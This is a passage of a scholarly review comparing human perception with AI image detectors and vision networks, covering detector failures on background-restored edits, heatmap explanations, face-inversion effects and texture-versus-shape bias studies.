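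Corvi2023 was right 75% of the time when the researchers showed it only the edited region, compared with 55% for the whole picture with its background restored. But the decoder also generated the edited region, so the detector may have found the same trace there rather than anything odd about the content. In a whole picture, the trace may cover too small an area for the detector to pick up. The researchers also trained four standard networks on restored pictures, and these reached 63% to 75% on such pictures. Further training raised B-Free from 81% to 85%. The restored pictures therefore contain usable evidence, but it is hard to learn.

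Tools that locate an edit show the opposite weakness, because many of them look for a region whose traces don't match the rest of the picture. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) scored such tools on how well the area they marked matched the real edit, with 1 as a perfect score. CAT-Net scored 0.89 when the original background was in place and 0.02 when the generator had redrawn the whole picture. Most whole-image detectors did reasonably well on redrawn pictures from older generators, but Mareen and colleagues left whole-image detectors out of the test with original backgrounds because they consistently fail there. This is close to a double dissociation between the two kinds of software, although deciding whether a picture is fake and finding the edit are different tasks.

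### People on the same kinds of picture

Nebioglu and colleagues also tested 153 people from ten countries. Each person judged 20 pictures, one at a time, as real or AI-edited. They correctly classified 71.6% of real photographs, 63.8% of standard edits and 56.2% of edits with the background restored. The 7.6-point drop between the two kinds of edit is statistically significant.

People's hit rate dropped by 7.6 points, while Hive's dropped by 73 and Corvi2023's by 78. The researchers conclude that "humans and machines fail together", noting that the detectors also fell to about 55%. That figure includes results for real photographs, so it isn't comparable with the 56.2% hit rate for people.

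People were not close to guessing, although the researchers suggest they were. They wrongly flagged 28.4% of real photographs, so if they couldn't tell the difference, they would have flagged about 28% of the edits. They flagged about twice that many. Restoring the original background reduced people's margin over that baseline by about a fifth and Corvi2023's by almost nine tenths. This is a clear dissociation between people and the detectors that had worked well on standard edits, with much larger differences than any in the deepfake study.

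People's hit rate fell less, but it still fell even though the edited region hadn't changed. Most of the drop came from faces. In pictures where the edit lay away from the main subject, people's hit rate fell from 70.6% to 55.1% for portraits, but only from 57.9% to 57.3% for indoor scenes. The decoder had slightly distorted the faces while redrawing them, and restoring the background removed those distortions. The perturbation therefore wasn't perfectly selective, since a person who judges a portrait fake because an eye looks odd may be right even if only the nose was edited.

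### Whether detectors' explanations match what people notice

A reviewer could in principle check a detector's evidence, usually with a heatmap that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the verdict. *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with the judgments of 100 people aged 18 to 50. Participants looked at fake images from a set of 52, clicked on one or two places where they saw traces of AI generation and explained their choice in writing. They didn't see the detectors' verdicts or heatmaps, so the study measures whether people and heatmaps pick out the same places, not how people interpret a detector's explanation.

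The researchers combined the clicks into a map for each image and compared each map with the output of 16 explanation methods applied to four detectors. They scored similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). When they grouped the clicks by the reason people gave, even the best combination of method and detector matched them only partly.

| Reason people gave | Best similarity |
|---|---|
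| Unnatural background | 0.18 |
| Nonsense writing | 0.22 |
| Impossible physics | 0.25 |
| Perspective, light and reflections | 0.29 |
| Texture and detail | 0.38 |
| Shape and anatomy | 0.38 |
| Famous person behaving oddly | 0.43 |
| All reasons about visual quality | 0.47 |
| All reasons about realism | 0.46 |

People were drawn to other people in the pictures, especially their faces and hands. The match between people and detectors was best in pictures without anyone in them, and worse for images from DALL-E 2, an older generator with more obvious flaws. Poletti and colleagues infer that the flaws people notice most in such images differ from what the detectors pick up.

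Even the moderate scores may make the heatmaps look better than they are. Most pictures have their subject near the middle, so two maps can overlap even if they are based on different evidence. When Kuturin and colleagues compared heatmaps with the true location of edits, a plain blob in the centre of the picture did about as well as their best map (0.462 against 0.466). Poletti and colleagues didn't include such a baseline.

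They also assumed that the heatmaps show what the detectors use. Kuturin and colleagues tested this by blurring the highlighted area and checking whether the detector's score fell more than when they blurred a random area. Twelve of fifteen heatmap methods passed this test on edited photographs, and eight passed on wholly generated images. The three variants of Grad-CAM, a popular technique, failed on both. Several of the methods Poletti and colleagues used are also variants of Grad-CAM. No method passed with an earlier detector that classified almost every edited picture as real. A mismatch between people and a heatmap may therefore arise because the heatmap misrepresents what the detector uses.

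*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that avoids this problem. Twelve annotators outlined visible flaws, such as warped edges and impossible reflections, in 3,035 fake images. The heatmaps of seven detectors overlapped these outlines by at most 9%. If the detectors relied on these flaws, one would expect them to catch fakes with visible flaws more often than fakes without any, but they did not do so consistently. Xiao and colleagues then trained a network both to mark the flaws and to classify pictures as real or fake. Its overlap with the outlines rose to 27%, but its classifications were no more accurate than those of a network trained only to classify, and still seemed to depend largely on other features.

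Newer detectors give written explanations for their verdicts. *EviDet* (2026) describes one that bases its explanations on a map of the evidence behind its verdict. Twelve people compared these explanations with alternatives in a blind test, and the researchers take their ratings as confirmation that the explanations are more faithful. But raters can only judge whether an explanation fits what they see in the picture. A detector could rely on the decoder's trace and still produce a convincing explanation about a badly drawn hand.

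## Inverted and altered faces in networks trained on faces

Inversion makes faces harder to judge for people and for many neural networks, including the 2020 deepfake detector. This shared drop in performance shows only that both are sensitive to inversion. Quite different processes can produce that sensitivity, so the drop does not establish that these networks process faces much as people do.

### Training on faces or on objects

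Tian and colleagues examined whether a network has to specialise in faces to show the effect. They compared VGG-Face, which was trained to tell 2,622 people apart, with AlexNet, an older network trained on general object categories. They retrained only the last layer of each network to identify 30 new people and 30 cups. That layer turns the features the network has already learned into an answer, so any difference between the networks would come mostly from their earlier training.

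The two networks also differ in design, so the researchers repeated the test with the training swapped. The F statistic in the table compares the extra drop for faces with the noise in the data. Values above about 3.9 are statistically significant here.

| Design | Earlier training | F | Larger drop for faces than cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Faces | 228.6 | Yes |
| AlexNet | Faces | 17.3 | Yes |
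| AlexNet | Objects | 2.6 | Not detected |
| VGG | Objects | 1.0 | Not detected |

Training on faces produced the effect in both designs, though much more clearly in VGG-Face. But VGG-Face also mistook 83% of the inverted faces for cups, while the object-trained AlexNet classified 99.7% of them as faces. VGG-Face therefore showed a more human-like drop than AlexNet but made less human-like errors. Tian and colleagues nevertheless take the confusion with cups as support for an old idea that people process inverted faces with the brain's mechanisms for objects.

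Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the same contrast between face and object training. They also trained a network on inverted faces, which reversed the effect. Another network, trained to tell cars apart, did worse on inverted cars.

Object training is sometimes enough to produce an inversion effect, however. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five object-trained networks and retrained only the last layer to separate faces from objects. Inversion lowered the networks' accuracy on faces by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points but did not lower it on objects. This doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because deciding whether a picture shows a face is a different task from deciding whose face it is. But an inversion effect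 alone isn't enough to show that a network specializes in faces.

### Moving features and swapping them

Inversion changes the whole picture, so it reveals little about which properties of a face a network depends on. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, made narrower changes to photographs of 48 women. They altered the spacing by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down, and altered the features by replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's.

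The researchers then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes, or two with mouths from different donors. There were 192 such pairs. Each of two face-recognition networks turned every picture into a list of 512 numbers, and the difference between two pictures was

dissimilarity = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Identical pictures score 0.

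Both networks responded more to changes in spacing than to changes in features. The type of change had an effect size (η²) of 0.78 in one network and 0.81 in the other, where 1 would mean that it explained all the variation left after accounting for other factors. Moving the mouth had more effect than moving the eyes. The networks had very different designs, but largely the same pairs differed most in both, with a correlation of 0.92.

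Strehle and colleagues checked whether the spacing edits had just changed more of the picture by applying the same formula to the raw pixels. The spacing edits did change the pixels more, but the effect size was only 0.11. Compared with the pixels, the networks' output showed larger differences for spacing and about the same differences for features. The researchers conclude that the networks amplify information about spacing and leave information about features unchanged. The first part is better supported, because distances between pixels and distances between learned features aren't on a common scale, so similar numbers needn't mean that nothing changed.

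The study had no human participants, so it is less clear whether this resembles human perception. Strehle and colleagues had not expected a strong difference between spacing and features, because earlier studies found one in people only when faces were upside down. These faces were upright, so the network might even differ from people in this respect. The result might also reflect the size of the edits, since the experimenters adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable but had no equivalent rule for the swaps. *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025), a later conference abstract, does report a resemblance between how a network and people respond to face shape.

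### How the effect grows with training

Comparing face-trained with object-trained networks shows that the kind of training matters, but not how the effect develops. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) therefore trained 1,224 networks of one design on different amounts of face experience. They used 64 combinations of number of people and pictures per person, ranging from one picture each of two people to 300 pictures each of 1,000 people. They trained 30 networks on each combination with up to 100 people and one on each combination with more people. Every training picture showed an upright White adult.

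The networks then judged whether two new pictures showed the same person. The pictures included upright and inverted faces, Asian faces and faces of infants aged four to six months. The score was the chance that a network would rate a random pair showing the same person as more similar than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

The table shows how much lower the score was for each kind of unfamiliar face than for upright White adults.

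| Training pictures | Inverted | Other race | Other age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10–99 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 100–999 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.089 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.191 |

All three gaps grew with training. Some growth is inevitable, because a network that can barely tell people apart has little accuracy to lose. But scores on inverted faces levelled off at a low level while scores on upright ones kept rising, so the networks weren't just getting better at faces in general. The inversion effect was also larger for White faces than for Asian ones in networks trained on at least a thousand pictures. Among networks trained on 10,000 pictures in total, using many people with few pictures each was not clearly better or worse than using few people with many pictures each.

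This is good evidence that training experience is enough to cause the inversion effect in such networks. The researchers chose the training pictures and kept the design and learning method the same. The effect was almost absent before training, so it wasn't built into the design, and no inborn preference for faces or social motive could have produced it. The reversal that Dobs and colleagues found after training on inverted faces supports this conclusion.

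The evidence on the other two effects is slightly weaker, because the unfamiliar faces might have been harder to tell apart regardless of training. For race, Guy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were better with Asian faces after training on Asian faces, but they cite no such reversal for infants.

Exposure to upright faces may not be enough to produce the effect without practice in distinguishing individuals. These networks were trained to tell people apart, with the correct identity given for every picture. In the study by Dobs and colleagues, networks with the same amount of face experience didn't show the effect when they were trained to classify objects and detect faces.

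### A man who usually sees faces upside down

A cause that is enough to produce an effect in networks may not be the only cause in people. Children learn from moving faces, with voices and social context, and rarely get a label for each view. Newborns also look more at upright faces than inverted ones, despite having hardly any experience of either. Guy and colleagues accept these limits and present their networks as a proof of principle, not a model of how the brain learns.

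The case of Claudio, a man whose head has been rotated backward by almost 180 degrees since birth, suggests that experience is not the whole explanation. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023) tested him in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*. The faces around him are usually upside down relative to his own. If only experience mattered, he should do better with ordinary upright faces, which he has seen most. If people inherit a mechanism tuned to faces in the same orientation as their own, he should do better with inverted ones.

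The table compares his accuracy with the average for 22 people of similar age. "Upright" means the eyes are above the mouth, whatever the position of the viewer's head.

| Task | Claudio, upright | Claudio, inverted | Others, upright | Others, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a face | 74.7% | 74.3% | 89.5% | 57.6% |
| Matching identities | 61.0% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 63.6% |
| Finding a face with flipped features | 91.5% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 51.0% |

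Claudio detected faces and matched identities about equally well in both orientations. Duchaine and colleagues infer from this that both experience and evolved mechanisms contribute. Guy and colleagues overstate the result when they cite his case as one of better performance with inverted faces. On the third task he did better with upright faces, which suggests that experience matters more there and supports the assumption that he has mostly seen faces in that orientation.

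Claudio is only one person, and nobody recorded the orientation of the faces he saw over his life. His brain may also have developed some other way of handling faces. Still, networks trained mostly on one orientation do much better with that orientation, and Claudio did not show that advantage on two of the three tasks.

### Flipped eyes and mouths in image generators

The network studies described so far mostly compare averages. A stricter test is whether a model and people respond alike to individual pictures. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, ran this test using the Thatcher illusion, in which people notice flipped eyes and mouths mainly when the face is upright.

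Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in photographs of 140 faces and presented the original and altered versions both upright and inverted, which gave 280 pairs. The analysis included 143 observers, who saw one picture at a time and rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. For each pair, the human score was the drop in average rating:

h = R(original) − R(altered)

The models were 25 openly available image and video generators. Such models learn by predicting the noise that has been added to a picture, or a closely related quantity. The prediction error, called the loss, tends to be lower for pictures that resemble what the model has learned. Fukiage averaged it over many noise levels and 20 random draws of noise, then calculated a model's unnaturalness score as

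u = L(altered) − L(original)

The subtraction is essential because a cluttered picture is hard to predict even if nothing in it looks wrong. The loss for single pictures had almost no relation to people's ratings. Subtracting the losses for two versions of the same face largely cancels out the effect of the background, the hair and everything else they share.

On average, the models reproduced the illusion. The alteration had an effect on people of 2.73 standard deviations for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. For the median model, the effects were 2.24 and 0.84. The pictures themselves can't explain this asymmetry because, as *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* points out in an earlier test of the illusion, the pixel difference between a normal and an altered face is the same whether both are upright or inverted.

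The scores also tracked people's ratings from pair to pair, with a median correlation of 0.75 and a high of 0.84 for the best model. But these figures combine upright and inverted faces, so a model could do well just by giving higher scores to all the upright pairs. After Fukiage removed the average difference between the orientations, the median fell to 0.41 and the highest to 0.53. The scores still resemble people's ratings, but the best correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation in ratings instead of 71%.

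The models' sensitivity to altered faces was distinct from their alignment with people's judgements. Sensitivity is how much a model's loss rises on average when a face is altered, and alignment is how well those rises match people's ratings. A model that penalised every altered face heavily and equally would be very sensitive but not aligned at all. More sensitive models tended to be better aligned, with a correlation of 0.66, but in 20 of the 25 models, sensitivity peaked at a lower noise level than alignment. Fukiage suggests that the overall layout matters most at intermediate noise levels, while fine details at lower noise levels raise the loss without improving the match with people.

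The separation was clearer in a second test, which used computer-generated scenes with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting. In all 25 models, sensitivity peaked at a cleaner stage than alignment did. Larger models were more sensitive to errors in reflections but matched people's ratings of them no better. People objected strongly to reflections that were slightly the wrong colour, but the models responded to these only weakly.

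### The same drop from different mechanisms

How far a shared drop supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely the drop would be without one. In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(shared drop | same mechanism) / P(shared drop | different mechanisms)

If many different mechanisms produce an inversion effect, people and a model are likely to both show it even if they use different cues, so finding it in both is weak evidence that they use the same ones.

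Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, show how a similar inference can go wrong. Psychologists had long debated whether dog or bird experts use the same mechanism for animals as for faces, and both sides assumed that inversion effects of similar size would support a common mechanism. Yovel and colleagues trained one network to recognise 30 people and another to recognise 30 individual birds, with 100 pictures of each. The two separate networks showed large inversion effects of similar size, but each only for the kind of picture it specialised in.

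Although these networks were separate systems, they were still of the same kind, with a shared design, learning method and earlier training on objects. Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, describe a model that works quite differently. It stores 1,000 patches from photographs of faces as templates and measures how closely each new picture matches them, without ever learning to identify anyone.

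When each template covered a bit over a third of the face, the model reproduced three effects that psychologists use as signs of holistic processing. Inversion made different faces harder to distinguish. Aligning the top and bottom halves of each face made it harder to compare the top halves of two faces. A change to the eyes was easier to identify in a whole face than in a picture of the eyes alone. When each template was about the size of an eye or nose, the inversion and whole-face effects shrank and the alignment effect disappeared, even though the small templates together covered the entire face.

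Tan and Poggio argue that holistic processing may consist only of using large templates. If so, a network trained to recognise people might develop something equivalent, and the two models would have more in common than their designs suggest. An inversion effect can't settle this, since both explanations predict it. The pattern of responses within one orientation is more informative, because a model can't match it merely by performing worse on inverted faces. On that measure, Fukiage's best generator resembled people only moderately.

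## Texture against shape in object recognition

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a perceiver used. If an image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the answer is better evidence of which cue the perceiver used. Psychologists call this a cue conflict, a test in which two cues in one input point to different answers.

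In the best-known cue-conflict experiment, people recognised objects by their shape and neural networks recognised them by their texture. Later experiments support a difference between people and many networks, but not the idea that those networks depend on texture instead of shape.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. They first tested the networks on simplified pictures. The networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as people did, but fell well behind people on black silhouettes and further behind on line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, but because they had learned from photographs, the cause might also have been a distribution shift, a difference between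 a model's training inputs and its test inputs.

The researchers therefore used style transfer to make pictures that looked more natural but still separated the two cues. This technique records a trained network's responses to two pictures. The responses at each position in the first picture describe its layout. The way responses to the second picture tend to occur together, regardless of position, describes its texture. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it matches both descriptions.

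The researchers started with 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, spread over 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured things often showed many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. All four networks classified every source picture correctly. The researchers then combined the objects and textures into 1,280 hybrids, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded the 80 hybrids whose shape and texture categories were the same.

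Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, known as shape bias, ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
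| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Two more groups of ten people saw the same hybrids with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the original group had. Those told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore.

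The networks' preference depended on their training pictures. The researchers retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of anything large. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five guesses included the right category 70% of the time. On the restyled photographs, the figure was 10%, even when the network had been trained on them. Local detail is therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, and training on it may do little to make a network learn more.

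### What the score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that very different networks can have the same shape bias. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of hybrids and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The first network recognises almost nothing, but both have a shape bias of 80%. Shape bias also rises if a network gets worse at recognising texture without getting better at shape. Something like this may have happened when Kim and colleagues stored networks' internal numbers less and less precisely, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, while their shape bias rose.

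The score also relies on both cues being recognizable, but a keyboard covered in elephant skin can look like only elephant skin. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the cues in the hybrids, agreement among participants was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks.

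If people can't recognize a texture, their choosing the shape is little evidence that they prefer to judge by shape. The people told to ignore shape may have kept naming it partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

A third problem is that the measured shape bias depends on the list of allowed answers. A network's first choice for a hybrid might be "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". If the list contains only cats and dogs, its answer counts as "cat". With the full ImageNet list, Kim and colleagues found that networks of the same general type as ResNet-50 named the shape in 4% of hybrids and the texture in 21%, on average. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

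People had just 16 options, so a fair comparison should give networks the same ones. But the networks had failed to recognise either cue in about three quarters of the pictures, which the restricted score doesn't show.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds objections to the pictures and to the way people answered. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. This favours texture in a network that pools evidence from the whole picture. The textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. For instance, parts of chairs remain visible in a boat made from a chair texture.

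Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object and left the object unchanged. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, about as much as it does after training on restyled pictures. A good part of the networks' apparent preference for texture may therefore come from the amount of texture in the test images.

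Burgert and colleagues also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Someone unsure of what they had seen might look for the icon with a matching outline. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't repeat the conflict test with words in place of icons, so it is unclear how much difference the icons made. The effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between people's 96% and the networks' results.

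### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows each cue separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The test has 6,000 pictures, 300 in each category. To check that the cues were clear, the researchers had 88 people classify 100 pictures each.

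| | Original hybrids | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people, shape | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between people, texture | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Networks' accuracy, shape | 4% | 46% |
| Networks' accuracy, texture | 21% | 63% |

The scoring changed too. A network ranks all the ImageNet categories for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct answer. A correct first choice earns 1, a second choice 1/2 and a hundredth choice 1/100. Texture preference is then

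texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the original hybrids but 0.49 on the new pictures, which is almost even. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the network doesn't rely strongly on texture. But the new test never makes the network choose between the cues. The researchers also picked categories in which networks could recognise one cue or the other, which may partly explain the even result. The test shows that the network can use either cue alone, but not which one it uses in an ordinary photograph.

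Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny changes meant to mislead it, strongly raises shape bias on the original hybrids, but on the new pictures it didn't make networks more sensitive to shape or to texture. Training on mixtures of pictures, or on pictures with parts hidden, increased sensitivity to both.

Kim and colleagues argue that their test is more reliable partly because its results match what we would expect from each training method. This argument is reasonable for methods designed to teach shape, but weaker for methods where the expectation is in doubt.

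### Taking a cue away

Cue suppression weakens one cue and measures how much performance falls. Burgert and colleagues used it to compare networks with 20 people on 800 pictures from 16 categories. There were five conditions:

- the original picture;
- the picture cut into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled, which disrupts the object's overall shape;
- the picture cut into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled, which also breaks up the outlines of its parts;
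- the picture smoothed with a filter that removes surface detail but largely spares edges;
- the picture in greyscale.

Each person saw only one version of each picture. It appeared for a fifth of a second, as in the original experiment, but people chose from words instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

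| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the 6 by 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. The drop to 28% is good evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel.

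The comparison between the two cues is less reliable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of a picture's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of its shape. A person or model that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Comparing people and networks on the same alteration avoids that problem. When images were smoothed, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. So the network may well rely on texture more than people do, even if it relies more on local shape than on texture. But it also lost more accuracy than people did under every other alteration, including greyscale, which suggests that it is also more fragile in general. There is no double dissociation to rule that out, because no alteration hurt people more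 than the network.

The choice of pictures makes the sizes of these drops harder to interpret. For most of the pictures, the researchers chose the ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These photographs probably contain several clear cues, so losing one would reduce accuracy less. The selection may also explain why the standard ResNet-50 was more accurate on the unaltered pictures than newer networks. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the share of accuracy kept after smoothing averaged 62%, compared with 80% on the selected pictures, though telling 1,000 categories apart is also a harder task.

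The results also depend on the rule for counting an answer as correct. The main analysis counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the researchers used the network's top answer instead, the newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 75% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, nearly closing its gap with humans, who kept 76%. The older standard ResNet-50 still fell well short, keeping 36%.

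The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so design can't explain why one kept 28% after the shuffle and the other 62%. Modern training may teach a network to use a wider range of cues. It may also just make shuffled pictures less strange to the network, since the training often includes pictures with missing or mixed parts, as the deepfake detector's did. Some newer networks, such as MobileNetV3, don't do well.

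The cues a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on everyday objects, medical images and aerial or satellite photographs. Shape mattered most for everyday objects, and colour was important in many of the medical collections. Texture mattered most in the aerial and satellite photographs, where it may distinguish a field from a residential area. Relying on texture is not always a mistake, and radiologists also need fine detail to read mammograms.

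### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues tested whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts, which conflict and suppression tests do not show. They used object anagrams, in which the same 16 square pieces form different animals depending on their order. For example, the pieces of a wolf might be rearranged to form an elephant.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, generated the pictures. At each step, the model calculated one change to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program combined the two changes and repeated the process until the same pieces could form either animal.

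There were 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. The score counts a pair only if the network names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs

Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1%. A network that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise because a network gets worse at texture.

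The results varied greatly among the 86 models, even between two networks of the same general design and size. The best models' results were close to people's.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Someone who checked only their ImageNet accuracy would take these for near equals. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

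Doshi and colleagues looked at training on restyled pictures, adversarial training, and a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. All three increased shape bias considerably, but the anagram score rose slightly or not at all. Across all the models, shape bias and anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

Networks don't seem able to solve the anagrams just by looking at the joins between neighbouring pieces, without taking in the whole animal. The researchers tested this with BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches. These reached 41% to 61% accuracy on ImageNet but only 1% to 6% on the anagrams.

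Further evidence comes from an experiment on DINOv2, which scored 61%. This network divides a picture into small patches that exchange information with one another. When the researchers limited the exchange in its middle layers to patches one or two steps apart, the anagram score fell sharply. Blocking only the exchange between nearby patches had little effect. The network apparently recognises the animals by relating distant parts of the picture.

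Familiarity may explain some of the gap between networks, since the anagrams look like black paintings on grey and the top models had far more varied training than ImageNet provides. But it doesn't easily explain a difference in the networks' internal descriptions. ResNet-50's descriptions of two different animals made from the same pieces remained more alike than its descriptions of two wolves made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, which scored 78%, the descriptions of the two wolves were more alike by the final layers.

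Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, raised shape bias in a way that may do more to make a network use arrangement. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, faint and low in colour and gradually became clear, based on measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, the version that most favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. Another version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

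Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity produced a stronger shape bias (73%) than simulating only the development of visual sharpness (41%). Presenting the same stages in random order produced less shape bias than presenting them in sequence, so more varied pictures alone don't explain the effect.

Lu and colleagues then tested networks on abstract shapes formed by the contents of a scene. The shape-favouring version named the shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs. The second network has a high shape bias but still grouped these pictures mainly by their background. This result, obtained without object anagrams, also suggests that a network can have a high shape bias without much ability to take in an overall shape.

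### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models combine an image network, called the encoder, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the original hybrids. On multiple-choice questions, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, above ResNet-50's 22% but below people's 96%.

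Rewording the question could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%. The encoders passed on information about both cues, but the language model tended to suppress one of them. A model that names the texture may therefore still have usable information about the shape.

Models trained with language often give more human-like results. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard encoders mostly relied on texture when shown small hybrid pictures, while language-guided ones relied more on shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest to people in the suppression experiment, and SigLIP did very well on anagrams. But language isn't necessary, since DINOv2 scored 61% on the anagrams after learning from pictures alone.

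*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on seven cue conflicts, none of them texture against shape. It covered the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families and a few related models, and compared their answers with those of 54,122 people. The conflict most like texture against shape combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. Others put a printed word over a picture of something else, or placed one picture partly in front of another.

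| Share choosing | Coarse structure over fine detail | Object over printed word | Foreground over background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 93.4% | 51.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 88.0% | 52.9% |

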